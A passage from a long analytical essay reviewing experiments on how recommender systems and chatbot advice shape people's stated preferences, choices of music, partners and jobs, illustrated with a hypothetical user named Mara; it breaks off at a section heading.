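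The obvious objection is that the predictions changed people's ratings without changing their taste. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about anchoring, in which seeing a number, even one from a wheel of fortune, pulls people's estimates towards it. The second row of the table supports the objection. A prediction shown after the episode moved ratings about as much as one shown before, and it can't have changed how much anyone laughed. According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), Bockstedt and his co-authors found that a precise number strengthens the pull, while a thumbs-up or plain stars weaken it considerably. This also supports the objection, because a taste for a sitcom shouldn't depend on the format of the rating shown.

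But anchoring on a bare number doesn't explain the last row, because 4.5 is the same number whatever its source. Viewers seem to have treated a prediction from a trustworthy system as evidence about the programme, or about themselves. In later experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) found that inflated recommendations also raised the price people would pay for digital songs, even when they had to listen to a sample first. That result is harder to explain as careless use of a rating scale, though a price is also a number people come up with on the spot.

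### Preferences that form when someone asks

The objection assumes that people have a definite liking underneath the rating, which the rating reports well or badly. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

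The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but set a higher price on the other when asked what they would sell each one for. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the other bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later did much the same with their own money.

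No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. Slovic (1995) concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the question influences the result. Choosing between bets draws attention to the odds, while pricing them draws attention to the dollars. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated this with a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

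People have some preferences before they are asked about them. MovieLens users who saw no prediction mostly gave films the same ratings they had given before, so their opinions had lasted. People probably construct their preferences most when they have little experience or the options are hard to compare, as is the case with much of what a recommender offers.

People can also explain preferences they never had. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and Hall called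 this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010) had supermarket shoppers pick between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched them. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

Choices between photographs or jams are trivial, and some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it. In a more troubling follow-up, Johansson and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between the same faces again. They now tended to pick the face they had originally rejected and then been tricked into defending. Their preference had changed because they believed they had chosen that face.

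Mara knows that the assistant picks her clothes, so she isn't being fooled in quite this way. But if a friend asks why she wears so much linen, neither of them can tell from how easily she answers whether the preference is her own. People who fall for a swapped photograph also answer easily, and they appear to pass both Westlund's test of answerability and Frankfurt's test of endorsement within seconds. This doesn't refute either theory, since both philosophers can reply that a quick excuse isn't real reflection.

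If a person forms a preference only when someone asks for it, there is little point in asking whether it was already her own, but one can still ask what she made it from. Brown accepts that people construct some desires. He imagines that his unhappy lawyer begins to want to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. He argues that such a desire still has to fit facts about her, such as which surroundings suit her and whose company she likes. He thinks it would be odd to turn oneself into a person suited to pursuits one naturally avoids.

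On this view, a constructed preference can be well or badly made. If it reverses when someone is asked to price the options instead of choosing between them, it depends heavily on how the question is asked. A preference that stays the same in a shop, in an argument with a friend and on a bad day is more plausibly the person's own. Christman's test of alienation has a similar requirement. Mara has had little chance to test her preferences this way, because for two years the assistant has asked nearly all the questions, always by offering another track to keep or skip.

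### Separating attention from information

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on MovieLens to find out why people watch what a system recommends. For each user, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one film to each of three groups, so that the groups had similar predicted ratings. Films in the first group could appear among the eight "top picks" on the home page. Films in the second group appeared only in a survey, which showed each film's title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like it and how sure they were. Films in the third group appeared in neither place. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

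Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the third group, about 1.4 per cent of those they saw only in the survey, and about 3.0 per cent of those recommended to them. Being shown a film in the survey therefore accounts for 0.2 of the 1.8 percentage points that a recommendation added. Aridor and colleagues attribute most of the rest to information. When users had been unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain about it and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2 per cent to about 5.7 per cent, while including it in the survey had no such effect. In a revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues report that the informational effect was stronger among less experienced consumers.

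If this holds for music, much of what looks like a new preference in Mara is a new belief. She plays the ambient album because she now expects to enjoy it. She may well be right, since MovieLens users' expectations matched, on average, the ratings they gave after watching.

Two features of the design blur the split between attention and information. The survey showed a poster, whereas the home page could show the same film repeatedly with a link to its trailer, so some of the effect that Aridor and colleagues attribute to information may come from repeated attention. They also measured how good a film turned out to be by the user's rating on a site that displays its own predictions, and Cosley and colleagues had shown that displayed predictions pull users' ratings toward them. The experiment also ran on a non-commercial site, whereas a company that earns more from some songs than others has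 a reason to recommend less honestly.

The experiment also suggests how someone's choices could narrow while her taste stays the same. Users avoided films they were unsure about, and watching one film made them surer about similar ones. Aridor and colleagues found this spillover only from watching a film, not from a recommendation alone. Suppose Mara has heard two good ambient albums and no new guitar band for a year. She is surer that she will enjoy a third ambient album than a new guitar band, so she plays the ambient album even if she likes both kinds of music equally. Her choices would probably broaden again if she tried a few guitar bands.

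If recommendations mainly inform people, they should help most where tastes differ. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large pre-registered online experiment in which average ratings steered consumers to better products when everyone agreed on quality, but brought no benefit when tastes varied. Algorithmic recommendations and filtered ratings each restored the benefit when tastes varied. This is evidence that a recommender can serve people's preferences without having to change them.

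### Shops, podcasts and films

Field experiments in shops also suggest that much of a ranking's influence works through attention. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) describes several. When the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, Ursu found that position affected which hotels people looked at but, once she accounted for that, not which they bought. On the furniture site Wayfair, personalised rankings led people to search more and made them more likely to buy. In a video-on-demand service, customers were less sensitive to the price of films in prominent slots. The customers in these experiments didn't know that anyone had altered the ranking, so some may have read a high position as a sign of quality even where it was random.

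Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that people heard a narrower range of music when algorithms drove their listening than when they searched for music themselves. Users whose listening broadened over time did so mostly by relying less on algorithms. The study was observational, so people may have let the algorithm play when they already wanted something familiar.

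*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. Some saw podcasts popular with people of their age and sex, and others saw podcasts picked to match their music history. Personalised picks raised podcast streams by 29 per cent. They reduced the variety of podcasts each person heard by 11.5 per cent but increased variety across users by 6 per cent. The simulated Amazon shoppers showed the opposite pattern of variety.

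Whether a recommender makes consumption more or less diverse seems to depend on the service and on what the recommender replaces. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used variation in Netflix's own recommendations to estimate that replacing the current system with one based on popularity would cut viewing by 12 per cent and make it less diverse. As in Aridor's MovieLens study, they attribute most of the increase in viewing to good targeting and little to mere exposure.

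These diversity figures don't measure taste. A listener who plays fewer kinds of podcast may have lost interest in the others, or may have found the two kinds she wanted all along. To tell which, researchers would have to remove her personalised recommendations and see what she looked for afterwards.

### Switching a feed on and off

The experiments closest to that test involve political content, because researchers in that field routinely measure people's attitudes before and after. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, who received either balanced or one-sided recommendations. The slant influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues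 gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and detected no significant change in political attitudes.

These null results are good evidence against fast, dramatic effects. But a single session on a video site is weak evidence about the effects of using an assistant for two years, and the Facebook and Instagram users had already spent years with the ranked feed before the researchers removed it.

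In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. Users who moved the other way didn't shift back, and neither group changed its party allegiance. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

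The same asymmetry could easily arise with Mara's taste in music, though that differs from opinions about a war. Over two years she has saved albums, followed artists and built playlists. If she turned the assistant off, her library would still supply ambient music, so Elster's comparison would give a misleading result unless someone reset the library too.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

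Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared revealed and stated preferences on the same posts. In February 2023 they collected the top posts from the feeds of about 800 Twitter users and the most recent posts from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about each post. Of the political posts that the engagement ranking chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts, which also left them feeling worse about the other political side.

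The engagement ranking worked passably for ordinary posts but failed on a type of content that people find hard to ignore. This supports the narrower version of Brown's complaint about feeds, which covers only cases where people's impulses and judgements conflict. The survey answers may also be unreliable. Someone who enjoys political fights may not want to admit it to a researcher, and a person who has never thought about whether she wants such posts will come up with an answer on the spot.

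Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommenders have a deeper problem than bad data, because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and relies on economic theories that behavioural research and philosophy have since undermined. According to the paper, developers usually justify recommenders by saying that they estimate users' preferences and recommend good items on that basis, which treats satisfying preferences as the measure of a person's welfare.

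The justification has two steps. The first is that Mara prefers what she chooses, and the second is that what she prefers is good for her. Amartya Sen attacked the first step in the 1970s, as Brown notes, and it fails for the phone users who set limits on themselves. The second fails if Mara's preference rests on a false belief or is one she would reject on reflection. Designers can't fix either step by predicting clicks more accurately.

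This doesn't mean that recommenders make people worse off. A doctor can relieve pain without a theory of welfare, and Bohren and colleagues found gains from algorithmic recommendations. But without such a theory, a company has no grounds for saying that a rise in listening hours has benefited Mara.

Predictions can also cause the behaviour that seems to confirm them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) connects recommender feedback loops to what computer scientists call performative prediction, in which a deployed predictor changes the data later used to evaluate it. Suppose Mara would give an album 3 stars on her own, but the service shows her a prediction of 4.5. If her rating shifts by 0.35 stars for each star of distortion, a rough estimate from the joke experiment, she reports about 3.5. The service's measured error falls from 1.5 stars to about 1, although its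 model of her hasn't improved, and it records the 3.5 as her taste.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts (2008) created an online music market to test whether a false popularity ranking could become true. More than 12,000 visitors could see how often others had downloaded each of 48 songs by unknown bands. For some visitors, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking. Many bad songs then stayed popular because people kept downloading them. But people's own judgement limited the false ranking's influence, and the best songs slowly regained their popularity. Visitors who saw the false ranking also downloaded less music overall.

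### Trials of user controls

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, platforms could let them state their preferences directly, but existing buttons for this work badly. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation analysed data from more than 22,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension that sent rejections to YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent. It is sensible to give up on such a button after a few tries, so low use is poor evidence that people are content with their feeds.

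Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed better controls and discussed them with 19 people. Their mock-up of TikTok had sliders for how much each kind of data counted, such as searches, stated interests or friends' activity. Another setting determined whether recent behaviour counted for more than older behaviour. A "data diary" showed how a user's own actions had changed what the feed offered, and it could also serve as the log needed for Christman's test. The participants wanted this kind of influence and said the features helped them understand the system. But the group was small and saw only a simulation, so the study can't show whether anyone would keep using the sliders over time.

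Schleef tested whether people recognise a recommender that works in their interest. He used lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 because he could measure each person's attitude to risk beforehand and so know which lotteries suited them. One algorithm ranked lotteries by their value to the participant, and the other by that value minus the lottery's cost to the platform.

On a scale where a certain $10 counts as 1, a cautious person might value an 80 per cent chance of $10 at 0.80 and a certain $5 at 0.71. The first algorithm puts the 80 per cent chance at the top. The second subtracts the platform's average costs of 0.80 and 0.50, which leaves 0 and 0.21, so it puts the certain $5 at the top and saves the platform $3 on average.

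Participants tried each algorithm for ten rounds and could then pay to raise their chance of getting the better one for the last ten. The platform's algorithm had led them to lotteries with lower expected value. On average they were willing to pay to avoid it, but the amount had little to do with how much each stood to gain. If people can't judge what a better algorithm is worth to them with cash prizes and ten rounds on each system, Mara has little chance of doing so when she is buying coats and has used only one assistant. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

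Another approach leaves the ranking to the platform but bases it on what people say. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) explores using ordinary language as the main record of a user's preferences, on the grounds that people form preferences about items' features rather than the items themselves. Mara could then ask for "slow music, but with singing" instead of waiting for the platform to infer it from the songs she skips.

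Milli and colleagues found that if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences, feeds would contain less anger and less hostility towards the other political side. They would also contain fewer posts from the other side, because people tended to say they didn't want them. Someone may want to hear from people she disagrees with and still say "no" to nearly every post they write. A feed based on those answers is one she might reject if asked about it as a whole.

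## Field evidence on recommended partners and jobs

If Mara dislikes a film, she can stop it after twenty minutes and pick another. Most people choose only a few partners or careers in a lifetime, so they get little practice, and leaving a marriage is much harder than turning off a film. These choices also change the people who make them, so a service that recommends a job to Mara may influence which options she sees, which one she chooses, and the standards by which she later judges it.

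### Choices that change the chooser

Under the usual theory of rational decision, a person considers how much she would value each possible outcome, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that this works mainly for medium-sized decisions. Her later essay *Big Decisions* (2006) compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for ordinary objects but not for atoms or outer space.

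She used "opting" to mean a choice that a person makes knowingly, cannot take back, and expects to be transformed by, and whose rejected alternative stays with them for years. She described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly but no longer minded it once it happened.

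Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting and drifting. Someone converts when a new outlook takes hold of her, and drifts when she takes one small step after another and sees only afterwards that her life has changed direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as this kind of gradual change, in which a smile leads to coffee and coffee to dinner. Recommenders probably encourage drifting more than opting. Mara replies to one person on her shortlist and agrees to a drink. Three years later she lives with him in another city, without ever having made a big decision.

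In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering someone a single chance to become a vampire. His charming minions think the choice is easy. But a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what she wants. The minions' enthusiasm doesn't help much, because they judge the life by vampire tastes. Paul also thinks that people who choose entirely by how others like them have fared give up their own perspective, and with it some authenticity. Many recommenders base their predictions on how similar people have fared. Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover the new life and the preferences that come with it.

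Agnes Callard objects in *Aspiration* (2018) that this makes people's most important changes look like leaps, when people usually work towards a new value over years. A student takes a music class because she suspects that classical music has something she can't hear yet, and she knows her present reasons for going are inadequate. If Mara asks for jobs that would teach her to lead a team because she hopes to become good at it, the resulting change is partly her own work. That is harder to say if the assistant simply sends her to a company where she picks up its values. Still, people come to love many things they never aspired to, often because of whom they married, and it would be strange to call all of those loves foreign to them.

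Richard Pettigrew tries to save the usual theory in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). An Oxford University Press blog post illustrates the problem with a parent who values parenthood far more after adopting a child than before, which raises the question of which valuation should guide the decision. Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and possible future selves.

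Suppose Mara now values a job at a small firm at 8 and one at a large company at 5. A year at the large company would raise her valuation of that job to 9, while a year at the small firm would leave her valuation of the small-firm job at 8. If her later valuation has weight w and her present one has weight 1 − w, the small firm scores 8 and the large company scores 5 + 4w. The large company scores higher only if w is above 0.75. Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is correct for everyone.

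If the assistant sends Mara to the large company, she will report a satisfaction of 9 after a year, compared with 8 at the small firm, even though the large company was the worse job by the standards she had when she asked. As with the final-reward objective in the formal models, later satisfaction can't by itself show that a recommendation fitted the person who asked for it. People may also accept changes in themselves that aren't improvements. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous, and a callous veteran may not mind being callous.

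### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid calculated a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions such as whether they believed in God or liked horror films. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, the site's co-founder Rudder (2014) wondered whether the percentage worked only because people believed it. To test this, OkCupid told pairs with a true score of 30 per cent that their score was 90 per cent. These users sent more first messages, and more of those messages led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of four messages.

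In a second test, OkCupid took pairs with true match scores of 30, 60 and 90 per cent and showed them a random score that was wrong two-thirds of the time, according to The Society Pages' *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014). Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) reports that a first message led to a conversation 17 per cent of the time when bad matches believed they were good, and 16 per cent of the time when good matches believed they were bad. The figure was 20 per cent for good matches who knew they were good, according to Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*. Real compatibility therefore added three percentage points among pairs who saw a score of 90, while seeing that score added four among pairs whose true score was 90.

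The experiment was too small to support Rudder's conclusion that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. He said in WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match* that about 500 people had sent messages. Even with 250 messages in each of two groups, chance alone would often produce a gap of three or four percentage points.

Exchanging four messages is also a poor measure of liking. A user who commented on Rudder's post said she had spent two hours at a time with 90 per cent matches who bored her, because their scores made her hope things would improve. The false scores influenced whom people wrote to and how long they persisted. OkCupid did not report whether couples who met through a false score later valued each other more or less than couples who met through a true one.

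Another of Rudder's tests suggests that people choose partners by features that matter less once they meet. OkCupid had an app that arranged blind dates, and its users mostly enjoyed themselves however good-looking their date was. Online, the women who used the app judged men by their looks as much as everyone else did. People willing to go on a blind date may care less than most about looks in person, so the result may not apply to others. But a recommender that learned from these women's clicks would have picked handsome men for them without making their dates any better.

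### Predicting who will be attracted to whom

OkCupid bases its percentage on the assumption that two people's answers help predict how they will get on. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), tested a similar assumption with 350 students at speed-dating events. The students first completed a questionnaire on more than a hundred traits and preferences, including personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. Each then had about twelve four-minute dates with people of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each person on a nine-point scale.

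The researchers split every rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5, Tom rates his dates one point higher than most people do, and Mara's dates rate her one point higher than they rate most people. Tom should then give Mara a 7. If he gives her 8.5, the extra 1.5 is his particular desire for her, which is the part a matching service charges money to predict.

The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that can find complicated combinations of traits without anyone specifying them beforehand. Using the questionnaires, the method predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how desirable others found them. It predicted essentially none of the variation in desire for a particular person beyond these two general tendencies, although this was the largest of the three parts. This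 variation wasn't just noise, because the method could explain 16 to 29 per cent of it when the researchers added reports from after each date, such as whether the two had felt chemistry.

An app could please Mara without knowing anything about her by showing her people nearly everyone likes. She would want to meet them, and the app could call its list personal. Detecting this would require checking whether she liked her own list more than somebody else's.

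The students were all of similar age, and a service for the general public can surely do better than chance by matching people on age, religion or whether they want children. Joel and colleagues also relied on what people said about themselves, while an app can observe whom its users write to. The researchers measured attraction after four minutes, which may be a poor predictor of who would be happy together after ten years.

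Later studies covered longer periods but started after people had met. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) followed 208 single people's interest in 1,065 potential partners for seven months. In 2020, Joel and many colleagues combined 43 studies of more than 11,000 established couples. People's judgements of the relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, explained up to 45 per cent of the variation in its quality at the start of the studies, and their own traits explained about 21 per cent. The partner's traits added little to these predictions. A matchmaker can't use people's judgements of a relationship that doesn't exist yet.

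### AI matchmakers

Dating companies have nevertheless started to take over more of the search. In September 2025 Meta added a feature to Facebook Dating called Meet Cute, which picks one surprise match for the user, at first once a week. In the first section's table, this is a change from a ranked feed to a proposal awaiting approval. Meta also added a chatbot that searches for partners from a written request and helps with profiles. Tinder began testing Chemistry, which suggests a few people a day based on users' answers to questions and, if they allow it, an analysis of the photos on their phones. Grindr's Edge also recommends dates.

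Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, told investors in 2025 that a new AI recommender on Hinge had increased matches and exchanges of contact details by 15 per cent. Users make these choices soon after a recommendation, much like OkCupid's four messages. The increase could come from better predictions of particular desire, from showing more people who are popular with everyone, or from users trusting the recommendations more. Photos and behaviour may contain information that the speed-daters' questionnaires missed. To test this, a company could introduce some users to their predicted best match and others to an equally popular person chosen at random, without telling either group which they got, and ask both groups about the introduction months later.

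### Suggestions that widen a job search

Researchers have tested job recommendations much more thoroughly than partner recommendations. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies at a computer laboratory once a week for twelve weeks. After three weeks, they offered half of the participants a new search page. Participants entered the occupation they wanted, and the page listed other occupations that people from that occupation often moved into or that needed similar skills. They could then search all the listed occupations at once or go back to the old page.

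The suggestions broadened the range of occupations in the search by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as three months of unemployment would have. Job interviews rose by 44 per cent overall and doubled among people who had been searching narrowly. Much of the increase came from searches outside the laboratory, so participants seem to have learned something they could use elsewhere. The study found no evidence that participants got more jobs, but it was too small to tell whether they did, and it did not assess the quality of the jobs.

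People who had been searching broadly narrowed their search. Belot and colleagues suggest that these job seekers took an occupation's absence from the list as a sign that it suited them less, and stopped applying for jobs in it. Similarly, if Mara's assistant never lists teaching jobs, she may conclude that she wouldn't be suited to teaching, even if the assistant left them out for an unrelated reason.

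The same researchers then ran a trial near Manchester with people who had been unemployed for more than five years on average (*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, by Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022). Among the 800 who used the search page, those who received suggestions searched nearly four times as many occupations as the control group. After ten months, 16 per cent of the control group had found a job that lasted six months, and the share was 3 to 5 percentage points higher among those who received suggestions. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and was no longer significant even at that level when the researchers included people who had never searched on the site.

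The suggestions also led people to enter significantly fewer occupations of their own, though the total number still rose because the software added so many. By these measures, the job seekers became more open-minded but also handed over part of deciding what to look for.

Larger trials have produced effects on employment that range from useful to barely detectable. In the Netherlands, *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* reports that employment, hours and income rose by 5 to 6 per cent after 18 months among job seekers from structurally poor labour markets who received suggestions of other occupations. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested 59 million recommendations based on people's clicks, which raised employment by 0.6 per cent. In a French experiment with more than 200,000 people, a website that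 suggested occupations and places had only modest effects on how its users searched, according to Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*

### What a job recommender should rank by

The trials so far compared receiving recommendations with receiving none. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compared different recommenders in two experiments with nearly 50,000 French job seekers. One recommender matched vacancies to the criteria that people had given the public employment service, and another predicted who would be hired. The vacancy that the second recommender ranked first for a person came, on average, 2,027th by that person's criteria.

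Bied and colleagues argue that a good ranking needs both kinds of information. If a is the probability that someone applies for a job on seeing it, and p is the probability that an application succeeds, their formula for the value of showing it is

Value = p × [−log(1 − a)]

The term in brackets estimates how much a job seeker would gain from the job, assuming that people are more likely to apply when they expect to gain more. Suppose Mara has a 10 per cent chance of applying for a museum job and a 2 per cent chance of getting it if she applies. For an office job, her chance of applying is 5 per cent and her chance of getting it if she applies is 6 per cent. The museum job scores about 0.0021 and the office job about 0.0031, so the office job ranks higher even though she is half as likely to apply for it. A system trained on applications alone would rank the museum job first.

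In the first experiment, people gave the highest ratings to vacancies from a mixture of the two systems. In the second, a system trained to predict applications and another that approximated the formula each got about twice as many applications as the system based on stated criteria. Very few people were hired through any of the lists, so the experiments provide little evidence about who ended up in a better job.

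The poor results of the criteria-based system are weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because the employment service set the weights. Occupation and skills together made up two-thirds of the score, while the lowest wage a person would accept made up less than 7 per cent. If someone cared mostly about pay, the system nearly ignored her stated preference. The jobs it picked were also harder to get.

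The formula measures a job's value by how willing a person is to apply, so it leaves out how the job might affect her once she starts. That simplification is reasonable for someone choosing between two similar warehouse jobs, but poor for someone deciding whether to become a nurse.

### Steering groups of people

A recommender can also steer groups of people towards particular jobs. The Manchester trial included a list of 18 occupations that require no qualifications. Among people who used the site and found stable work, those in the treatment group were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to have found it in one of these occupations. The comparison includes only 151 people, and the suggestions may have affected who found work at all, but the difference is large. People who had been out of work for years may well have welcomed the suggestions, but whoever compiled the list also influenced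 what work many of them now do.

Peter Kuhn and Shuo Zhang (2024) tested whether four Chinese job boards recommended different jobs to men and women, using pairs of invented applicants who differed only in sex. Where the recommendations differed, the jobs shown to women had somewhat lower advertised wages and required slightly less experience. The wording of the advertisements differed much more, with far more stereotypically feminine language in those shown to women. The French system that predicted hiring used age, sex and number of children among its inputs, whereas the criteria-based system used none of these. Bied and colleagues did not report whether the hiring-based system recommended different jobs to men and women, but a system trained on past hires can learn which applicants employers tended to choose as well as who would do the job well.

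Steering has another drawback when many people get the same advice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Denmark that varied the share of job seekers in each region who received recommendations. Where the share was below half, recipients' hours and earnings rose by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. Where it was higher, recipients competed more with each other for the same vacancies, and the benefit shrank. If everyone in Mara's field used the same assistant, it could recommend a job that suits her perfectly but reduce her chance of getting it by recommending it to others too.

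### Whether people come to value what they were shown

The studies differ in which effects they measured.

| Study | Options seen | Choice made | What people later valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder, false scores | The same profiles with different scores | More messages and conversations | Not measured |
| Joel and colleagues, speed dates | About twelve people each, with no recommendations | Stated desire after four minutes | Not measured |
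| Belot and colleagues, Edinburgh | A wider range of occupations for most | Broader applications, more interviews | Not measured |
| Belot and colleagues, Manchester | Nearly four times as many occupations | More work in suggested occupations | Only whether the job lasted and what it paid |
| Bied and colleagues, France | Different vacancies from each system | Ratings, clicks and applications, with few hires | Not measured |
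| Kuhn and Zhang, China | Different jobs for men and women | Not measured | Not measured |

Staying in a job for six months is some evidence that it suits the person, but people also stay in jobs they dislike because they have rent to pay. Nearly everyone benefits from higher earnings, whatever their other values, so a rise in earnings isn't evidence of whether those values have changed.

Researchers could measure a change in values with a fairly small addition to an ordinary trial. Before assigning job seekers to groups, they would ask them to rate descriptions of several kinds of work and say what mattered to them in a job. A year later, both groups would rate the same descriptions again. If the group that had received suggestions of care work now rated it higher than the control group did, the suggestions would have changed what people wanted, either directly or by getting some of them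 into care work. The researchers could then compare each person's new job with what she said she wanted at the start, which would show whether the recommendation had suited her original preferences.

Mara could do a rough version herself by writing down what she wants from her next job and rereading the note a year later. If she no longer agreed with it, she would know that she had changed, but not whether the cause was the assistant, the job or being a year older.

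## Trials of chatbot advice on personal decisions

The job trials mostly changed which openings people saw. A chatbot can also tell someone what to do and argue for it, and researchers have recently begun testing this advice in randomised trials.

Suppose a chatbot advises Mara to apply to a large company, and she does. If she followed the advice without changing her mind about anything, that is compliance. If the chatbot convinced her that large companies train their staff well, so that she now thinks the job would serve an aim she already had, that is persuasion, which works through her beliefs. If she came to care about working somewhere famous, which never mattered to her before, that is a preference shift.

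A trial that counts job applications can't distinguish compliance, persuasion and a change in preference, because an applicant would send the same application in each case. The difference would show only later. If she was only complying, she would stop applying for jobs at famous employers when the chatbot stopped suggesting them. If it had persuaded her that these jobs offered good training, she would stop when she learned that the training was poor. If she had come to prefer famous employers, she could keep applying despite both.

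### Following the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured whether 2,302 UK adults followed a chatbot's advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, and each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the researchers told the model to stress safety, told it to give concrete advice, and gave it personal information about the user. The ninth, a control group, talked about hobbies.

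Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

Three in five people also reported following advice from the control chat about hobbies, in which the researchers hadn't told the model to advise anyone. Much of the 76 per cent figure for advice on matters such as health or marriage may therefore reflect how people respond to any friendly suggestion, or what they think researchers want to hear. The difference of 16 percentage points isn't a clean measure of the chatbot's influence either, because the two kinds of advice weren't equally easy to follow: trying a new walking route is easier than confronting a manager.

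Neither figure shows what people would have done without a chatbot. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would be counted as following a chatbot's advice to see one. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is slight evidence against the idea that they already planned to do it. A better control group would describe their problems, receive no advice, and later report whether they had done what a chatbot would have suggested.

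People reported following advice about health most often (73.0 per cent), then relationships (70.5) and careers (64.8). Only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6 per cent, so the paper apparently counted people differently for this comparison. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People didn't become detectably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences, and 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice.

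The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it. The advice may still have been good, since someone who leaves an unhappy relationship may well be miserable three weeks later. But the result weakens the argument that people should defer to a chatbot because doing so makes them happier.

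### Two opposite recommendations

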